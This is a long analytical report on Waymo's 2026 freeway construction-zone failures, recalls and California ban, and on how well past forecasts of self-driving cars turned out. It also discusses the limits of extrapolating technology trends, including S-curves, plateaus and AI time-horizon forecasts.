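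According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix on April 11, 2026 and five more there on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its operations staff tracked closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. A passenger quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) described the car swerving around huge trucks and speeding away from the police, and said he had "felt utterly helpless".

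Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones. Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. An update improved recognition of the zones, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a zone. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

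Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report the return until July 29. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

### The second suspension

Despite the fix, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

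The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of the Waymo pulling briefly onto the shoulder to overtake and an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. Most drivers understand at once that they should stay behind the police during a traffic break, but software that has rarely encountered one may treat the patrol car like any slow vehicle with free space beside it.

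Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

On November 11 the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones. He told KQED that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective action after the incidents in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

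The order applied only in California, but on the same day Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued operating normally on city streets and, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said the construction-zone episodes had caused no collisions or injuries, called them "largely isolated incidents", and said it was working with the DMV to resume.

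On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and as of November 30 Waymo had no remedy except to keep its cars off freeways. California has set no date for lifting its restriction, and Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and respond to them properly.

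### Why the failures came in groups

Waymo's recall filings and later reports describe 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones in 2026. Eighteen of them took place on four days, with five cars on one day, seven on another and three on each of the other two, so most were not isolated incidents. Every car runs much the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next.

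The formula for completed trips assumes that each mile carries an independent risk, but a fleet of identical drivers can go for weeks without a problem and then fail seven times in one night. A long stretch without problems, such as the two months after the July return, is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than its mileage suggests. The number of different closures the cars have met matters more. Identical drivers also have an advantage, because one good update can remove a mistake from every car at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

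The published data are not enough to determine whether the June update helped. Waymo does not report its freeway miles separately, so incident rates before and after the update cannot be compared, and its crash comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Human drivers also make mistakes in construction zones, where crashes kill about 900 people a year in the United States, but those deaths cannot be compared with cases in which a car enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

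The DMV had reason to act before a collision. Road workers rely on cones to keep traffic out of a closed lane, and a car that enters at speed removes that protection even if no one is in its path.

### The hard remainder or separate long tails

One reading of this history is that highway driving is easier to automate than city driving, and most of the supervised record supports it. Cameras and a modest computer could follow a motorway in 1995, and Tesla and others also began with freeways. Pedestrians, cyclists and junctions create many more conflicts per mile in cities, which is presumably why casualties per mile are nine times as high on urban roads in Britain. Aurora's trucks also reached driverless operation on one interstate with far less driving than Waymo has done in cities.

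Waymo was slow to add freeways despite its long experience in cities, which suggests that city driving is not simply harder than freeway driving. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million driverless miles, nearly all on ordinary streets, and the company had been testing on freeways for years. Within a year of opening its freeway service, Waymo had to close it twice for the same kind of failure.

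The other reading is that each operating domain has its own long tail of rare situations. Closed ramps and police traffic breaks belong mainly to freeways, and years of city driving gave Waymo's software little practice with them. Cities have other rare situations, such as stopped school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records. NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall's update worked, since most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's other recall of November 19 concerned hand signals at junctions. In one case a car followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer and then had a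 collision.

Weather and geography also create rare situations. Anderson (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that a Waymo drove onto a submerged road in San Antonio in April and ended up in a creek, and that floods stranded others in San Francisco in November. More generally, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), cars entering new cities keep meeting situations nobody had prepared them for.

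The driverless record fits separate tails of rare situations on freeways and in cities better than it fits a hard remainder, but the tails overlap. Cones and police officers appear in both places, so a car that learns to handle them in one should do somewhat better in the other. Alternatively, Waymo's cars may misread closures just as often on city streets, where they move slowly enough that the mistake rarely alarms anyone. In that case the freeway's tail would be no longer than the city's, and Waymo's difficulty would come from the greater harm each failure can do on a freeway. Waymo could publish its incursions into closures per mile for freeways and for city streets, which would distinguish these explanations.

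The pace of Waymo's expansion is better evidence that experience transfers unevenly. Waymo has become much quicker at adding new cities. Its first driverless rides in San Francisco came about a year and a half after it opened in Phoenix, but by November 2026 it was operating in 13 to 15 metropolitan areas, depending on the count. Freeway service, however, took five years to open and is closed again.

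### Several curves instead of one

The average distance between failures across all roads can fall even while a self-driving system improves on every type of road. Suppose a car goes 100,000 miles between failures in the city and 20,000 on freeways. If it drives only in the city, its average is 100,000 miles. If the company then moves 30% of its miles to freeways, the failure rate becomes 0.7/100,000 + 0.3/20,000 failures per mile, or about one every 45,000 miles. The average would fall sharply even though the service had become more useful, and it would recover just as sharply if the company withdrew from freeways.

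Full self-driving means driving anywhere a competent human could, so it depends on the domain where the cars perform worst. A single progress curve through supervised motorway trips, city taxi rides and freeway rides combines different tasks, and its slope depends on the order in which they were attempted. Separate curves for each domain, with speed, weather and supervision held fixed, could show whether returns are diminishing within it. Overall progress would then depend on how quickly the slowest curve rises and how many domains no one has started to measure.

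## Forecasts of self-driving and how they turned out

Executives usually predicted that self-driving cars would arrive much earlier than they did, often by five years or more. People who weren't selling the technology were generally more accurate, though one of the industry's best-known critics was far too pessimistic.

These scores count a service as driverless even if remote staff advise the cars. Under a stricter definition, there may be no company with a driverless service yet. If a forecast's date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the error recorded so far is only a minimum, and it will grow until the event happens.

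### Company promises

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that "you can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience a self-driving car, which set a deadline of September 2017. In spring 2017 Google's project, by then called Waymo, began giving selected families in Phoenix rides with a safety driver in the car, so Brin was right if supervised rides count. The public could not take driverless rides until October 2020, three years after the deadline.

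Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has made the most forecasts and the boldest. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a list of them that the journalist Victor Luckerson compiled in 2019. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In April 2019 he said that in 2020 a million Teslas would have self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention".

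Brooks answered the last of these forecasts by predicting that on December 31, 2020, no Tesla taxis would be carrying the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver. The investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat the taxis if there were a million. Tesla had no such taxis until January 2026.

Musk's recent targets have been smaller, but he has missed those too. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, and a month later he changed this to doubling the fleet, to about 60 cars. He also wanted Tesla to reach six more cities by the end of 2025, but it reached none of them in time, according to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Axios reported that by June 2026 Tesla had driverless cars in two of the six, Dallas and Houston, and 69 registered robotaxis in all of Texas.

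Carmakers mostly predicted that self-driving cars would arrive around 2020. Nissan said in 2013 that it would have several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would put a "high-volume" car without a steering wheel into a ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Nissan's cars still need a supervising driver, and Ford abandoned its plan in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, but never had as many as a thousand cars on the road.

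Waymo's 2018 vehicle deals indicate how large a fleet the industry leader expected to need. In March it announced a deal for up to 20,000 Jaguars, and in May it agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler. In November 2026 its entire driverless fleet was 4,488 cars, about 5% of the combined maximum of 82,000. The deals did not commit Waymo to buying that many, but it probably would not have negotiated for them if it had expected to need only a few thousand.

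Brooks also keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. His standard is strict, because he does not count a service as driverless if remote staff help the cars. A more lenient judge would probably say that a few came true several years late.

### Predictions by Brooks and Kurzweil

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year.

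| Brooks's prediction | Not before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such services in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, with dedicated cars |
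| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far from met in late 2026 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks's forecast for San Francisco was about eight years too pessimistic. He acknowledges that Waymo's service there "looks and feels like" the one he described, but he does not count his forecast as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and Waymo sometimes drops him a short walk from his house.

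The objection about remote help has some merit, since Waymo's cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut partly because staff could not answer their requests for advice quickly enough. But Brooks's prediction was about where the taxi would stop, which remote advice doesn't change. In 2024, passengers could use a service that Brooks had not expected before 2032.

Brooks's good record elsewhere is partly a result of how he worded his predictions. A forecast that something won't happen before 2028 is correct whether it happens in 2029 or never, so it can fail only by being too pessimistic, while a company's deadline can fail only by being too optimistic. Comparing the two records therefore exaggerates the difference in skill, although Brooks did well to choose 2025 for ten cities when many executives expected far more by 2021.

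Ray Kurzweil expected governments to rebuild their roads for self-driving cars, but engineers put the sensors in the cars instead. In a book published in 1999, he predicted that by 2009 "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that drivers could sit back once their cars had locked on to the road's sensors. He expected nearly all roads to have such systems by 2019. Neither prediction came true. The technology was already known, since researchers had shown in 1997 that cars could follow magnets buried in a San Diego freeway. Kurzweil also expected automated driving to reach long-distance roads before local streets, but Waymo started with local streets and moved to freeways later.

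### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He lowered it to 50–60% in mid-2017 and to below 50% by 2018.

Christiano lost the bet because only Phoenix clearly qualified by July 2023. Elsewhere, Cruise and Waymo restricted their services by waiting list, area or time of day. Waymo began carrying invited members of the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, which brought its total to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). The event he had bet on therefore happened about two years and seven months late, taking almost ten years instead of the just over seven he had allowed.

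The dozen bets count as one observation, because they all depended on nearly the same event. An event given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten, so the loss alone is weak evidence about Christiano's judgement. He later thought he should have estimated 30% to 40% in 2016, since he had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field and had given too little weight to experts' doubts. But he considered 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. The pandemic had set back ride-hailing, and slightly better technology could have brought the tenth city years earlier.

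When Christiano conceded the bet in July 2023, someone asked whether he would take the same bet for July 2028, and he said yes. His median was 2.5 years, or about the end of January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He gave 3.5 years, or early 2027, for a harder version that also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within each city, allowing for days lost to bad weather. Within a minute of posting these estimates, he had raised the first from 2 to 2.5 years and the second from 2.5 to 3.5, and he told readers to take the changes as a sign of how unstable the numbers were.

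Two months before the date for the easier version, Waymo was still in only five cities, as Wessling (2025), in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*, reported. It then doubled that number by the end of February. The exact date on which Christiano's condition was met depends on how one reads it:

| What counts | Tenth city | Delay from his median |
|---|---|---|
| Any company's service, including by invitation | February 2026 | About a month |
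| Waymo only, including by invitation | April 2026 | Two to three months |
| Waymo only, open to anyone | August 2026 at the earliest | At least half a year |

Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, so only nine of Waymo's ten areas in February counted. Las Vegas would be the tenth if Zoox's service there is included, which was already carrying approved passengers in a small part of the city. Otherwise the tenth was Nashville, where Waymo began admitting people from its waiting list in April (Waymo, 2026). The strictest reading gives a later date because Waymo did not open its Houston service to everyone until August 20 (Waymo, 2026). Denver and San Diego, also among the 50 largest, joined the list soon afterwards, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*.

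Christiano's second forecast was far more accurate than his first on any of these readings. It was also easier to make, because it covered a period a third as long and by 2023 Waymo had a working service that it could repeat in other cities.

### A forecasting tournament

A forecasting tournament records every forecast before anyone knows the answer, so it is a less selective record than the bets and headlines that happen to survive. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) describes a contest in which nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts about electric and self-driving cars between July 2017 and August 2018. Eight of the 17 questions were about self-driving.

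The crowd of forecasters was initially optimistic on six of the eight forecasting questions, but became more pessimistic on five of those six as the deadlines approached. Five of the eight questions had unfavorable outcomes for self-driving. For example, General Motors did not test a car in New York by April 2018, and on July 1 no company held a California permit to test without a driver.

The crowd's most conspicuous failure was a forecast that was scored as too pessimistic under a generous ruling, but was right on the ordinary meaning of the question. The crowd gave only a 15% chance that Waymo would launch "a driverless transportation service open to the public" before July 2018, and the organisers ruled in March that Waymo had done so. More than a year later, Waymo's Phoenix trial was open to only about 400 approved people, and Brooks wrote that every self-driving deployment in the world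 still had a safety person on board.

### Surveys of experts

The largest recent survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), includes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. The median forecast was 8% among the panel's 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 12% among the general public.

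The question covered cars at Level 4 or above, which the organisers told panellists had provided 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the study, forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which means the share would roughly double every year between those dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he said he expected manufacturing and city-by-city regulation to hold deployment back even as the technology improved.

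The experts' figure of 7.3% for 2027 already looks too high. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week at the end of 2024, a 0.27% share, which implies a market of about 55 million trips a week. If the market is still that size, Waymo's half a million weekly rides in 2026 are a share of about 0.9%. Reaching 7.3% would require about four million rides a week, eight times as many. Mayland's 2.2% would require about 1.2 million, which is possible only if growth speeds up again. Neither figure is evidence about self-driving specialists, since few of the panellists work on cars.

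The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people who do. In January 2025 it questioned 91 decision-makers, 43 of them from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia, according to Movemnt, a transport publication. The table compares their answers with those from the previous survey, as given in McKinsey's *Where to next?*

| Milestone | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
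| Large-scale robotaxis worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| Pilots of private cars that drive themselves in cities | 2030 | 2032 |
| Viable driverless trucks | 2031 | 2032 |

In the two years between the surveys, the expected wait for robotaxis and self-driving trucks fell by only one year, and the wait for private self-driving cars stayed at seven years. Two surveys are too few to establish a pattern of slipping forecasts, and the respondents may have changed.

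Consultants' forecasts have slipped much further. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported research suggesting that shared, electric, self-driving cars could account for a quarter of the miles driven in the U.S. by 2030, or about 800 billion miles a year. Waymo's cars drove 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so driverless mileage would have to grow about 4,000-fold in four years to reach that level. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles* now forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

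Some newer forecasts may be too pessimistic. Perrone estimated in 2024 that the computers in cars would need to become about 1,000 times as powerful to plan around everyone on a busy street. At one doubling every 2.5 years, that would take about 25 years (2.5 × log₂(1,000)). But the estimate assumes that cars plan by something close to exhaustive search, and Waymo's cars already drive in crowded cities without it.

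### How large the errors were

The next table measures the main forecasts against what had happened by December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: automated long-distance roads | 1999 | 2009 | 17 years late, still unmet |
| Brin: ordinary people can ride | 2012 | 2017 | 3 years late |
| Nissan: several self-driving models | 2013 | 2020 | 6 years late, still unmet |
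| Musk: "complete autonomy" | 2015 | 2017 | At least 8 years late |
| Christiano: ten cities (60%) | 2016 | 2023 | 2.6 years late |
| Ford: high-volume driverless car | 2016 | 2021 | 5 years late, abandoned |
| General Motors: driverless taxis at scale | 2017 | 2019 | 7 years late, abandoned |
| Brooks: no pick-up anywhere before 2032 | 2018 | 2032 | 8 years too pessimistic |
| Musk: a million cars that need no attention | 2019 | 2020 | 6 years late, still unmet |
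| Christiano: ten of the 50 largest cities (median) | 2023 | 2026 | One month to more than half a year late |

Eight of the ten forecasts were more than two years too optimistic. The median error is at least five years, but the sample consists of famous forecasts rather than typical ones. Chief executives make headlines when they say driverless cars will arrive in two years, and engineers who expect it to take fifteen rarely publish a date. Executives also had reasons to choose early dates, since they were raising money, hiring engineers and, in Musk's case, selling software to car owners based on what it would do later.

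Christiano's account contradicts the common story that everyone was too optimistic. He recalled that most people he consulted in technology and academia thought a 50% chance of a self-driving service in ten cities by 2023 was too high, and that the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. His bets support this, because each needed someone willing to stake money against him, but they also selected for sceptics, since people who agreed with him had no reason to bet. Three engineers are a small sample, and someone who doubted that a service would reach ten cities could still have expected one to open soon in a single city.

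Brooks remembers the mood differently from Christiano. He writes that many readers in 2018 found his predictions very pessimistic, though he now thinks they were slightly optimistic overall. Both memories can be accurate, because Christiano was asking individuals for a probability, while Brooks was arguing against a public mood that executives had largely created. In the tournament, the only one of these records that doesn't rely on memory, the crowd was too optimistic at first and corrected its forecast within months.

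### Errors about technology and errors about deployment

Musk's early forecasts were wrong about the technology. By 2020 Tesla had sold hundreds of thousands of cars with the hardware he had in mind, and they could have started working as taxis immediately if the software had been good enough. Waymo mainly misjudged deployment when it ordered its minivans. Its cars were carrying the public without drivers little more than two years after the order, but after eight years Waymo still had no use for most of the minivans.

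In 2019 Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and was then running Aurora, said that small deployments would begin within five years and that the cars would then phase in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks quoted only the longer figure, as evidence that full self-driving was decades away, and a reader of his article added the five-year forecast. Urmson was right about the small deployments. But he had also said that year that tens of thousands of driverless vehicles would be on the road within five years, and in May 2025 Waymo, the American leader, had about 1,500.

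Brooks, by contrast, expected it to take longer than it did for a car to be able to pick up passengers almost anywhere in San Francisco, but his date for ten cities was close. Christiano's lost bet falls between the two. The technology was not ready for the public until 2020, which left less than three years to reach nine more cities, and Waymo needed more than five years.

The electric-car questions in the 2017–18 tournament show the same gap between a technology's progress and its use. Kapoor and colleagues found that battery costs fell quickly, but all eight questions about sales, charging stations and factories turned out badly for electric cars. For self-driving, respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey ranked high costs as a bigger obstacle than technology or liability. Their forecasts for 2030 therefore depend largely on costs, and better software alone would not make them come true.

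## What self-driving implies for extrapolating technology trends

Most people who forecast self-driving relied on judgement. A forecaster can instead measure how fast a technology has improved and assume the rate will continue. This has worked fairly well for predicting the costs of many technologies, but it works much less well for predicting when a trend will level off or when a product will be good enough to use, which were the hard questions about self-driving.

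### Testing the method on past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six rules for extrapolating technology costs. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and beer. They then tested the rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed.

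Two simple rules forecast costs well. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of total production. This is the learning curve that battery prices follow. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than Moore's. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

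The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially as well. Suppose cost falls as C = Ae^(−mt) and total production grows as Q = Be^(gt). Eliminating the time t gives

C ∝ Q^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law. For lithium-ion batteries, a price fall of 13% a year and a learning rate of 20% fit together if the total number of cells ever made grew by about 54% a year.

Switching from one law to the other therefore does little to protect a forecaster from large errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast has a large error, the other's usually has a similar error in the same direction. The forecasts should diverge only when the growth of production changes. Waymo could become such a case, because its yearly mileage is growing much more slowly than it did in 2024. If reliability depends on miles driven,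 Waymo's reliability should also improve more slowly.

Wright's law also fits space launch, one form of transport that has improved quickly since 2000. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost of launching a kilogram into space falls by about 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload ever launched. Each doubling of that total therefore cuts the cost by about 21%, a rate similar to that for batteries, and the fit is closest for the years since 2000. This result comes from fitting past data, not from testing forecasts.

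### How the errors grow

Nagy and colleagues measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this error grew linearly with how far ahead they forecast, at about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster at longer range. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or about a factor of five either way.

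Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year permanently raises the path of future costs. To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value and added τ times the average change over the previous m years. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to

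τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true rate of progress. The table shows both for forecasts that use five years of data.

| Years ahead | From shocks | From the uncertain rate | Typical error (one-year forecast = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 9.1 |

Uncertainty about the rate becomes the larger source of error once a forecast covers a longer period than the historical record. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because good years tend to follow good years, but they grew with the forecast horizon almost as predicted.

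They then forecast the price of solar panels from 33 years of data. The price had fallen by about 10% a year, so their central forecast was a drop from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030. They still gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be higher than the 2013 one.

At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, which is mild evidence of diminishing returns across many technologies. The true tendency may be stronger, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude nuclear power.

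Their data also cover only costs. The only vehicle series covers 21 years of American cars, whose cost fell by about 8% a year. Nothing in the data resembles a service that is useless until its failure rate falls below a threshold.

### Estimating the ceiling of an S-curve

Extrapolating a constant rate assumes that the technology is nowhere near its limit. An S-curve has a limit, so it might seem a safer choice, but early data contain almost no information about where the limit lies. The usual formula is

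y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly

y ≈ (Ke^(−rt₀)) × e^(rt).

Early data can determine r and the quantity in brackets, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged. The table shows three imaginary self-driving systems that all start at 100 miles between failures and double that distance every two years at first.

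| Year | Ceiling 100 (thousand miles) | Ceiling 200 (thousand miles) | Ceiling 1,000 (thousand miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 14 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | 67 | 91 |
| 24 | 80 | 133 | 286 |
| 30 | 97 | 188 | 762 |

After ten years the three systems differ by less than 3%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as another. No real record of self-driving is accurate enough to show such a difference. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that, in practice, S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise got an extremely wide range for the ceiling from simulated data that covered only the early and middle stages.

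Some forecasters think an earlier estimate can still be useful if its uncertainty is stated. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, cites a study by Debecker and Modis that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random noise and tabulated the errors. These tables help only someone who already knows that the technology is following an S-curve. The review also warns that fitted curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

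A recent AI forecast can be tested as new models come out. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading AI models. These horizons measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. The curve's midpoint was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published in February 2026. Because an S-curve's midpoint is half its ceiling, the fit implied that horizons would never exceed twice their level on that date.

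METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have grown almost thirtyfold since June 2025.

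Ge and colleagues used their curve to show, correctly, that the same data could support a plateau as well as an exponential. They did not offer it as a firm forecast. They also proposed a model that multiplies separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, and proved that a series of such curves can look exponential until the last one passes its midpoint. This is a mathematical form of Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, except that growth ends when new methods stop arriving. Their fit put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026, so it is too early to rule out this model.

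People who extended the exponential did better, but some of them expected too little. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat more than the long-run trend implied. Less than two months later, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth would return to its old pace of one doubling every seven months, which had not happened by November.

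### How often progress stops

Even a technology far from its physical limits can stop improving for decades. AI Impacts' catalogue of plateaus covers eleven technologies. It lists 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years, so the technologies spent about 45% of the time on a plateau.

Some technologies stalled even after fast progress. Lasers raised the record for the brightest artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then stayed the same for 19 years. The average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and was still flat when the data ended in 1970. The altitude record for crewed flight had stood for 53 years when AI Impacts published the list in 2023.

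The choice of technologies makes plateaus look more common than they probably are. Three series come from a 1981 book on innovation, and the other eight come from AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in progress. A jump is easiest to see after a flat stretch, so a search for jumps is likely to find plateaus too. Most of the eight are also records, which stay flat until someone builds a taller tower or a longer bridge. The average plateau length is uncertain because AI Impacts judged the plateaus by eye. Several plateaus had also not ended when the data did, which makes the average too short.

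This explains most of the apparent conflict with Farmer and Lafond, who found much steadier trends. A cost series averages a whole industry's work each year, and Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that did not improve. Measures of self-driving include averages, like costs, such as the crash rate of a large fleet, and single events, like records, such as the opening of freeways to driverless taxis. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes has been flat for about a year, compared with five years for the shortest plateau in the catalogue.

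### Self-driving as a warning about AI

Several writers expect AI in general to follow the path of self-driving, with capable systems arriving years before dependable ones. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) wrote that the AI industry in January 2025 felt much like the self-driving industry in 2018, when he believed large-scale service was close. In 2019, Brooks used the missed forecasts for self-driving to argue that AI able to do everything a person can was also much further off than its promoters claimed. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because turning a new method into reliable products and getting people to use them takes much longer than inventing the method.

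The first public driverless service came ten years after Google's 100-mile drives, an example of what Karpathy calls the "demo-to-product gap."

*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article by a former NHTSA safety adviser, drew more specific lessons. One was that AI fails in ways its developers do not predict. For example, Tesla owners had sent NHTSA 758 complaints by May 2022 about their cars braking hard for no visible reason. Another was that models go out of date as the world changes. A Cruise car hit an articulated bus in March 2023 because its software had estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of an ordinary one. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 supports both lessons.

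Later evidence counts against other claims in the article. It said that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but by June 2026 Waymo's cars had been in about half as many rear-end crashes with injuries as human drivers would have been. It also said that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information", which is hard to reconcile with models that complete a week of software work.

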